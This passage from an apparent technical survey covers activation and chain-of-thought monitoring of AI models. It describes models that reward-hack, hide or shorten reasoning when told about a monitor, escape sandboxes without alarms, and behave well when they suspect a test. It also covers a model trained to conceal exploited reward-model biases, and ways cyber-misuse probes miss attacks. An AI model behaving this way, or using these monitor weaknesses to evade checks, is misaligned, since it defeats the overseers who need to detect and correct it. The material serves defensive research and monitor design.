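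These percentages somewhat exaggerate the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on the first two tests, while the third counted only the highest possible safety rating as a pass. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe action from 18% to 55%, and having a second copy of the model criticise each proposed action raised it to 80%. A reading that shows a model has detected danger is therefore weak evidence that it will avoid the risky action.

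Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tried to predict the act itself. They estimate the probability that the agent's next step will be risky as

Pr(y_(t+1) = 1 | z_t, c_t) = sigmoid(w·[z_t, c_t] + b)

Here z_t summarises internal signals from the agent's reasoning at step t, and c_t describes the circumstances, such as the previous action, the number of steps so far and whether the environment offers a way to cheat. One internal signal is the score of a reward-hacking probe like those used to detect cheating in programs. The other is the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

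H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and low when the model strongly favours one. For each signal, Wilhelm and Kao recorded the average over the reasoning, the final value and the trend towards the end.

In the test, a Qwen model did household tasks in a text game with added commands that let it cheat, for example by choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task was complete. An "exploit" is any use of these commands. A "bad action" is any undesirable step, including an invalid command. The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold falls. Random guessing scores the base rate, 0.530 for bad actions and 0.025 for exploits, so the table gives the gain over that rate. It also gives the share of risky steps caught by flagging the riskiest 20%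 of steps.

| Target | Signals | Gain over base rate | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action | Activation score | 0.020 | 20% |
| Bad action | Entropy | 0.102 | 26% |
| Bad action | All internal signals and context | 0.164 | 31% |
| Exploit | Activation score | 0.109 | 68% |
| Exploit | Activation score and entropy | 0.131 | 61% |
| Exploit | All internal signals and context | 0.111 | 60% |

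The activation score alone caught about 20% of bad actions, roughly what flagging steps at random would catch. With all signals, the monitor caught 31%, close to the 38% maximum possible when more than half of the steps are bad. Many bad actions are plain mistakes, which a probe for reward hacking is unlikely to predict, but a model may well be uncertain before it makes one. For exploits, the activation score alone raised the measure from 0.025 to 0.134 and caught the largest share. Adding context did not consistently improve the results for exploits.

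### The highest score and the most exploits

Wilhelm and Kao ran five versions of the agent. They had trained one on ordinary examples (Control), one on examples of reward hacking (Hack) and three on mixtures with a growing share of hacking examples.

| Version | Average activation score | Exploits | Bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.495 | 0.3% | 42.7% |
| Mix05 | 0.816 | 0.7% | 39.9% |
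| Mix10 | 0.283 | 4.9% | 55.5% |
| Mix50 | 0.894 | 45.0% | 77.2% |
| Hack | 0.966 | 1.9% | 60.4% |

The Hack version had the highest score but seldom exploited the game, while Mix50 exploited it much more often. Mix10 scored lower than Control but exploited the game more. The exact rates are doubtful, because a 45% rate for Mix50 would mean 274 exploits in its 609 steps, and the paper counts only 184 across all five versions. A rate of 22.5%, the paper's figure for choosing the easy grader, would fit that total, and Mix50 would still have the highest rate.

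The Hack version scores high partly because Wilhelm and Kao trained the probe to tell Hack from Control. They interpret a high score as a sign of a latent internal state that makes exploits more likely but doesn't always lead to one. They argue that uncertainty and surroundings determine when it does.

That interpretation is reasonable, but it doesn't explain this result. All five versions played the same game with the same opportunities to cheat, and Hack and Mix50 had the same average entropy (0.465). The difference must come from something else in how the two models choose actions. Perhaps Hack had learned to cheat on written tasks but rarely did so with the game's commands.

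Some of the monitor's success at predicting exploits could come from recognising the Mix50 version, which accounted for about three quarters of all exploits but only 8% of the steps. That would not explain all of it, because the activation score also predicted exploits among Mix50's own steps, with an AUROC of 0.834 in the most favourable setting. Subtracting the reward-hacking direction reduced cheating in selected tests of the mixed versions, so the direction has some influence on behaviour.

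Surroundings matter in a more basic way. The probability of harm at the next step is a sum over the actions a that are available to the agent:

Pr(harm) = Σ_a Pr(a | z, c) × Pr(harm | a, c)

Suppose the agent that pays bills is in an internal state that gives it a 30% chance of paying an unverified invoice, and that 10% of such invoices are forged. The probability of harm from this action is 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%. If the operator removes the payment tool, this action no longer adds to the total risk, even if the agent is just as willing to skip checks, because an internal state creates risk only when the agent's environment makes the harmful action possible. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, likewise lists a model's propensities separately from its affordances, such as access to tools.

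An agent's internal state depends partly on its surroundings, though, because it usually learns from its prompt which tools it has. When Gong and colleagues deleted the part of the prompt that shows Qwen3-8B how to write a tool call, the probability of a call fell from 0.85 to less than one in a million. Giving an agent a payment tool can therefore change its activations as well as its options, so low scores from before it had the tool are poor evidence that it will be safe afterwards.

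## Beliefs and reasoning that the model does not write down

The easiest way to find out why an agent is about to pay an unverified invoice is to read its written reasoning, if there is any. Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, and a text monitor can search it for a plan to skip the checks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, recommends investing in this kind of monitoring but warns that it may be fragile.

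A text monitor can use only what the model writes. A monitor that reads activations could in principle also detect beliefs the model doesn't write down, because everything that affects the next token passes through the activations. If a belief changes what the agent does, it must also change the activations. Finding that change is hard without knowing in advance what to look for.

### How much written reasoning still reveals

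The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

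The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of maths problems solved without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Success in controlling the wording of its reasoning, OpenAI's test | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same, AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
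| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a monitor that reads the reasoning, after an instruction to evade it | nearly 100% | below 11% |

The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra scored about 40 minutes in AISI's December results and that no earlier model scored above 6. The minutes are an estimate of how long a strong student would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

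OpenAI measured control by giving the models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or to alternate between capital and small letters. The table gives the results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, since longer reasoning is harder to control. In one case, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about something else. Astra answered correctly, but its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, which would have given a text monitor no information about the question.

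These tests measure what Astra can hide when instructed to. Without that instruction, its reasoning was still less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra more often wrote very little or nothing. When both models wrote equally long reasoning, the gap closed on some tasks but remained on others. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning looked independent of the opinion.

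OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When the prompt mentioned that monitor, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught them all.

A monitor that checks only a model's actions can miss an escape. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI used such a monitor while models tried to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, and it refused in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped without an alarm in about 16% of all runs there. AISI tested a pre-release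 version with its safeguards switched off.

The decline will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after pretraining can also do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. Mistakes in training may add to the problem. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that accidentally training against the written reasoning can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional, and that later models may partly inherit the misleading style if developers train them on the affected reasoning.

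Written reasoning is still useful on hard tasks. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which introduced the tests that OpenAI later ran on Astra, found that monitors did better with the reasoning than with the actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. It also found that asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind its replies improves detection.

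The Astra system card has stronger evidence. OpenAI gave the model a programming task and told it to secretly solve a maths problem at the same time, hiding the answer in the code. Astra normally needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve such problems. It solved some of them, but a monitor with the full record always detected the extra mathematics. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside text about something else, so a harmful plan that takes a long chain of reasoning would probably still be visible.

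Many harmful choices need no such chain. A model can deliberately give a wrong answer or decide to trust a doubtful invoice without writing out any reasoning. It may also recognise a safety test immediately and behave well only because it is being tested. To detect such short thoughts, an operator has to look at the activations, preferably with a method that does not require someone to name the thought first.

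### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LATENTQA*, trained a language model to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. They built the training data from instructions whose effects they already knew:

1. Write an instruction, such as "Be a pirate", and follow it with an unrelated message, such as a question about the colour of the sky.
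2. Run the target model on both and save its activations.
3. Have OpenAI's o1 write questions and answers about the behaviour that the instruction calls for, such as "What is the model's goal?" and "To sail the Seven Seas".
4. Insert the activations into a copy of the target model, called the decoder, followed by one of the questions.
5. Train the decoder to give the matching answer, by minimising −log p(answer | activations, question).

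If the decoder always received the activations from the instruction, it could learn to read the instruction's words from them. In some examples, Pan and colleagues therefore gave the decoder only the activations from the later message, which still carry some information about the instruction through attention.

The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the target and inserted activations from its layer 15 at the decoder's input, so that all the decoder's layers could process them. They trained the decoder on 16,732 examples. In one demonstration, a hidden prompt told the target to be Claude Shannon, and the user asked for a sentence with the word "antidote". The reply mentioned a codebreaker and encryption, which would suit Alan Turing equally well. Given only the activations from the user's request, the decoder answered that the model's most famous discovery was information theory. In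 a wider test of this kind, the decoder beat GPT-4 by 10.8 percentage points, although GPT-4 could read both the request and the reply.

In this example the activations reveal something that the visible conversation does not settle, but an operator could have found it more easily by reading the hidden prompt. The training answers all describe things that someone deliberately put into the text, so a decoder trained on them has to generalise far beyond them to report a belief that the model formed by itself.

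Karvonen and colleagues call models of this type activation oracles. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Karvonen and colleagues found an oracle answers better if it first learns to reproduce text from activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained several oracles of their own with a simple recipe. Rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

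A question also gives the oracle a hint. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

A natural language autoencoder needs neither questions nor known answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed version is English text. It consists of two language models, both made from the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one prompt token and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only that description and produces a vector.

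Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not start from plain copies of the target, because a model that has never seen an activation as input writes nonsense about it. They first had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. The main training then repeated four steps:

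1. Take a batch of activations h from one layer of the target, each scaled to length one.
2. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions z of each.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into a vector AR(z), and measure the squared error ‖h − AR(z)‖².
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser's lower-error descriptions more likely.

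Suppose an activation is (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from one description, an error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and (0, 1) from another, an error of 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the first. A penalty also keeps the verbaliser close to its starting point so that its text stays readable.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

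FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E denotes an average over many activations. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the average error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of that model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation where the model replied in Russian, the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the data. An auditor using an oracle would probably not have known what to ask to get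 the same clue.

### Unstated awareness of being in a test

In a safety test, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a blackmail scenario like the one in the emotion experiments, and in one run the model declined to blackmail anyone. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how it will behave in real use.

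To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had another model check the 50 descriptions for signs of test awareness. They counted a transcript as test-aware if at least one description showed these signs. The checking model agreed with two of the researchers 97% of the time on 186 descriptions that they also labelled by hand.

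A single mention of a test is enough to count a conversation as test-aware, so rare errors add up. If the verbaliser wrongly mentioned a test in 1% of its descriptions, independently each time, it would flag about 40% of ordinary conversations with 50 descriptions each (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Results from evaluations therefore need to be compared with results from real use. The method flagged two of 50 internal programming sessions, or 4%. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. According to Noqta, a technology site, the rates were about 16% for a test of destructive programming actions and 26% for a programming benchmark, compared with under 1% for conversations on Claude.ai.

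The researchers could not check the model's beliefs directly, so they tested whether the readings changed when the beliefs should have. Besides comparing tests with real use, they added a direction for test awareness to the activations in six evaluations. The readings rose in all six, and fell when the researchers subtracted the direction instead. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, such as by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the measurement. The readings fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the changes were small enough to be noise.

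These checks show that the readings track how test-like the situation is, but they are weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. Both sessions flagged in real use were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method can flag a conversation because testing is its topic, much as a probe for cheating can respond to an article about cheating. The steering check has a related weakness. The researchers derived the direction from a prompt stating that the model was in a test, so the result mostly shows that the verbaliser detects this direction when it is present.

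The method also misses cases. In the blackmail evaluation, the model's text showed awareness of being tested more often than the descriptions did, probably because the descriptions covered only 50 tokens of a response thousands of tokens long. Even descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions, since a rate of 20% does not mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

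A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. But rereading the conversation might lead the model to a conclusion it had not reached while answering, and a deceptive model might lie.

Anthropic has since added internal readings of this kind to its audits. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator with tools for examining activations reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

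As cheema points out, the figure does not show how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model might take more care in a test, or it might do something destructive because it assumes nothing is real. The 43% may also include cases where the model wrote its suspicion down, as models often do. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found written suspicions of a test in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest.

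### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help an investigator who does not know what is wrong with a model. Anthropic had earlier trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

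An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then questioned this model with various tools. The agent passed only if its report established that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon, so finding the chocolate bias alone was not enough. Some agents passed with only conversation and a sparse autoencoder, without access to the training data. Noqta reports a success rate of 12% to 15%, compared with under 3% for the baselines. The autoencoder did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model.

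When agents could search just the documents from the first stage of training, they usually found the Oxford study quickly and the autoencoder added nothing. The benefit also depended on the layer. An autoencoder for a layer just before the midpoint produced mentions of reward models, while one for a layer two thirds of the way up produced mentions of individual biases only.

The source of the successful descriptions is also uncertain. The verbaliser began as a copy of the dishonest Haiku, so its weights already contained information about the fictitious study. It might have mentioned the study because the activation carried that information, or because the activation triggered what was stored in the verbaliser's weights. Both cases are useful to an auditor, since the verbaliser inherited the information from the model under investigation. But an operator reading the model at runtime needs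 to distinguish them, because they want to know what is influencing this particular answer.

### Fluent descriptions that are false

The verbaliser's claims about the text are easy to check, and many are false. For a passage on Korean historical records, it named a source the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

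A false description can still reconstruct an activation well, because the reconstructor only needs enough information to produce the right vector. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean source still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. A description could also leave out the model's suspicion about the user and reconstruct the activation almost equally well, if that suspicion accounts for only a tiny part of the activation's variance. Even at an FVE of 0.8, a fifth of the variance is unexplained.

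Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran several checks on the descriptions:

- Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names and quotations.
- Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one on average, but the difference was too noisy to judge single claims.
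- Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French barely affected the reconstruction, so the two models had probably not developed a private code.

All of this concerns claims about the text. It is not known whether the same rules hold for claims about what a model believes, which are the claims that matter for safety. A separate robustness test, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, does not classify even implausible descriptions as false, because nobody can rule out that they reflect something in the model's computation. The verbaliser may also still be writing plausible guesses, because in the first stage of training it learned its style from Claude's guesses about what a language model would be thinking.

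Interventions provide better evidence. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, had the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into vectors, and steered Opus with the difference at a single token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the descriptions had captured something the model was using. However, small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus gives even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service. In a similar experiment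 on a rhyming couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time.

For now, investigators can best use a description to find beliefs worth checking. An operator who blocked a payment because one description mentioned fraud might be acting on a fabricated claim.

### Too slow for every token

The verbaliser is as large as the target model and generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 1,000-token answer would therefore mean generating half a million tokens. Describing even the 50 tokens sampled in the test-awareness study takes about 25,000. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and agents often produce longer ones. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day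 and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

An operator could still have the verbaliser describe a few chosen activations, such as the last one before an agent sends a payment, if the payment can wait for the description. An activation oracle that answers "yes" or "no" would be faster, but the wording of the question might bias its answer. It would take less compute to use descriptions before release to find out which beliefs matter, and then train ordinary probes for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that future reconstructors could produce such probes directly from a written description. Each would take no more compute to run than any other linear probe, but would need the same testing before anyone relied on its alarms.

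## How activations become an alarm during generation

To turn a probe that scores well on stored examples into an alarm, its operator also has to decide which layer to read, which labels to train on, how to combine the scores of thousands of tokens, where to set the threshold, and how quickly the system has to respond. Two teams have described these choices in detail for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues built probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents the Iris Cyber Probe, which reads activations from Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI.

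### Layer and labels

Both teams settled on a single layer. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through the network, while Alfano and colleagues tried three layers for each type of probe. Iris did best on layer 26 and a simpler probe without memory did best on layer 30, so the best layer depends on the probe as well as the model. Reading one layer keeps the saved activations small enough to store on disk, so researchers can train many candidate probes without rerunning the language model.

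The labels determine what the probe can locate. Suppose a user asks an agent to wipe a company's database, the agent refuses, and the user then asks for help with a spreadsheet. If the whole conversation is labelled "harmful", training also raises the probe's scores for the refusal and the spreadsheet request. For Iris, a language model split each conversation into passages covering one request, action or explanation each, then answered a series of policy questions about each passage. A passage received a label only if every plausible line of answers led to the same verdict. One passage can contain both an agent's reasoning and the command that follows, so an alarm during the reasoning counts as correct instead of premature.

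Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes on passage labels and on conversation labels. They compared the probes by partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that guessing still scores 0.5. In one matched pair, the probe trained on passage labels scored 0.90 for harmful requests and 0.86 for harmful assistance, while the probe trained on conversation labels scored 0.64 and 0.61. Training on conversation labels worked slightly better for ranking whole conversations (0.958 against 0.947). Conversation labels may therefore be good enough for an operator who only reviews conversations afterwards, but not for one who wants to interrupt a particular answer.

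### Pooling the scores of many tokens

A linear probe gives each token t a score s_t = w·x_t + b, which is positive if the token looks harmful. To judge a text of n tokens, the operator has to pool these scores into a single number S. Kramár and colleagues compared five ways to do this:

- Mean: S = (1/n) Σ_t s_t
- Moving average: S = max_t E_t, where E_t = αs_t + (1 − α)E_(t−1) and E_0 = 0
- Attention: S = Σ_h [Σ_t e^(q_h·y_t) (v_h·y_t) / Σ_t e^(q_h·y_t)]
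- MultiMax: S = Σ_h max_t (v_h·y_t)
- Rolling window: S = max_t R_t, where R_t = Σ_j a_j (v·y_j) / Σ_j a_j, a_j = e^(q·y_j), and j runs over the w tokens that end at t

In the last three, y_t is the activation after it has passed through a small neural network. Each head h has its own learned vectors: q_h determines a token's weight, and v_h scores its harmfulness. The rolling-window formula is for one head, and the probes used ten heads by default. The team set α to 0.5 and w to 10. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier proposed the moving average in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* to help probes handle long texts.

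The mean fails when a long harmless text contains a short harmful passage. Suppose ten consecutive tokens out of 1,000 score +5 and the other 990 score −1. The mean is (10 × 5 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.94, close to the −1 it would be without the harmful passage. With equal weights inside the window, the highest-scoring ten-token window scores +5. The moving average reaches 4.99 by the end of the passage.

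Attention pooling can give the harmful tokens enough weight to keep the pooled score high, but only up to a certain text length. If each of the ten harmful tokens has 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the pooled score for 1,000 tokens is (5,000 − 990) / (1,000 + 990) = 2.0. With the same weights and 100,000 tokens, it falls to (5,000 − 99,990) / (1,000 + 99,990) = −0.94. A probe trained on short texts can therefore miss the same passage in a long one.

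Taking a maximum avoids dilution but raises false alarms on long texts, because every additional token is another chance to cross the threshold. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n

which is 1% for 1,000 tokens, 63% for 100,000 and 99.99% for 900,000. Neighbouring tokens in real text aren't independent, so the rise is slower, but it goes in the same direction.

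The rolling window is a compromise because it takes the maximum of short averages. If one harmless token scores +5 among tokens that score −1, the maximum is +5 and the moving average rises to 2, but no ten-token average with equal weights rises above −0.4. The window can still raise a false alarm, but only if several high scores occur close together.

All of these rules can run while the text is being generated. For attention pooling, the software can keep each head's numerator and denominator as running sums and add one term to each at every new token, so it doesn't have to recompute over the whole text.

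### From short training texts to long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on prompts, before Gemini had written any answer. They trained most of their probes only on short texts, because saved activations for texts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training hardware's memory. No prompt appeared in more than one split.

| Data | Training | Setting the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
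| Ordinary short requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Short attack requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless security questions | yes | no | yes |
| Conversations about security, harmless or escalating to an attack | yes | no | yes |
| Long harmless coding requests | no | no | yes |
| Long texts that contain an attack request | no | no | yes |
| Attack requests disguised by jailbreaks | no | no | yes |

The long harmless texts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code from public repositories. In the long attacks, a harmful request appeared at the start of similar material, at the end, or just before the last repository.

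To set the threshold, the team minimised a weighted average of the error rates e_i on the validation sets,

Σ_i w_i e_i / Σ_i w_i

with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. A false alarm on an ordinary request therefore counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and the alarm would otherwise mostly interrupt innocent users. The last column of the next table uses the same kind of weighting over all the test sets.

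| Classifier | Long harmless texts flagged | Long attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Rolling window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Attention, trained on long texts too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
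| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.4% | 3.7% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 2.2% |

These results fit the arithmetic. Probes that take the mean missed nearly every long attack, while those that take the maximum caught nearly all of them but flagged many harmless texts. The paper's figures show that attention pooling misses too many attacks in long texts, as the dilution argument predicts, although the paper describes the problem as too many false alarms. Training on long texts fixed this at 22 times the training cost, and the rolling window did nearly as well without them. An automated search, in which a language model proposed about 2,500 probe designs, also arrived at variants of MultiMax.

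Prompted Flash and Pro had slightly lower weighted test error than the paper's best probe, although the paper says in places that this probe outperforms the language models. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The probes still look very good for their running cost, which the paper estimates at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's.

Better pooling did not make the probe robust to the other changes in the data. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of the attacks that escalated over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, while prompted Flash missed 14% and 21%. Kramár and colleagues also acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

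### Asking a language model only when the probe is unsure

A cascade can combine the probe's low cost with the language model's better handling of unfamiliar text. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds on the probe's score S:

- If S ≤ τ₁, let the request through.
- If τ₁ < S < τ₂, ask the language model and follow its verdict.
- If S ≥ τ₂, raise the alarm.

A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The team highlights a setting that sends about 8% of requests to Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade can have a lower error than Flash because the probe and Flash make different mistakes. When the probe's score is extreme, the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong, so sending those requests to Flash too would add errors.

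The size of the improvement is uncertain. The team varied the thresholds and plotted the results on the test data, which probably makes the best setting look slightly better than it is, and most of the uncertainty ranges overlap. The saving is large regardless, because most requests never reach Flash. Cunningham and colleagues had also found that linear probes work well as a first stage. Used alone, their probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

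### A probe that carries a memory

The Gemini probes judged prompts. Alfano and colleagues designed Iris to score every token of an agent's work, including requests, reasoning, tool calls and results. At each token, it compresses the 5,120 numbers of Beam's activation into 64 features and uses them to update a memory of 128 numbers. The update, called a minGRU, has the standard form

m_t = (1 − g_t) m_(t−1) + g_t c_t

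where c_t is a candidate value computed from the current token and g_t is a number between 0 and 1. This is a moving average with a learned α that depends on the token. Iris can therefore keep a piece of evidence for thousands of tokens or replace it at once. A logistic formula turns the memory into a score. The whole probe has about 350,000 parameters.

The training data contained about a million labelled passages from 52,387 conversations, more than half of which came from real deployments. The training penalty gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens in each passage. This encourages at least one high score in a harmful passage and discourages any high score in a harmless one.

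The team set thresholds so that at most 5% of the harmless conversations in the validation data would raise an alarm. They compared Iris with several language models used as text monitors. Kimi K3 caught more harmful passages than the other language models did. The isolated requests in the table come from CyberSecEval, an outside benchmark.

| Measure | Iris | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
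| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Isolated harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

Iris's advantage is mostly in finding where the harm occurs. Part of its lead on passages comes from flagging more passages overall, harmful or not, but it also had a higher partial AUROC (0.88 against 0.78), which compares the two monitors at equal false positive rates. On whole conversations, they were nearly tied. On isolated requests, all three text monitors in the study did better than Iris at low false positive rates.

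The comparison on passages also favours Iris because it was trained on the same kind of labels used in the test. Each text monitor made one call to a language model per passage, whereas the labelling procedure made many calls. Iris could therefore beat a text monitor without being better than the labelling procedure.

Nearly all the false alarms on passages came from conversations that also contained real harm. Iris flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless in those conversations, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless ones. Many of the flagged passages looked harmful when the team read them, so some of these alarms probably reflect labelling errors. Others may occur because the memory keeps the score high for a while after a harmful request.

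In one held-out example, a user described destroying a company's billing records as a routine "sanitization pass" for a system being retired. Iris flagged both the request and the passage containing the agent's reasoning and commands. Kimi K3 flagged neither, rating them 55 and 50 out of 100, below its thresholds of 63 and 73. Alfano and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

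An alarm also has to come early. In 2,828 harmful conversations, the first alarm came during the first harmful passage in 56%, before it in 10% and after it in 28%. The other 6% had no alarm. Of 15,507 recorded attacks by an automated attacker, 1,282 had got past Beam's own safeguards. When the attacks were replayed, Iris flagged 1,171 of these before the answer began and another 24 during it, which would have cut the attacker's success rate from 8.3% to 0.6%. But the attacker had no chance to work around Iris, because it had received no feedback from it.

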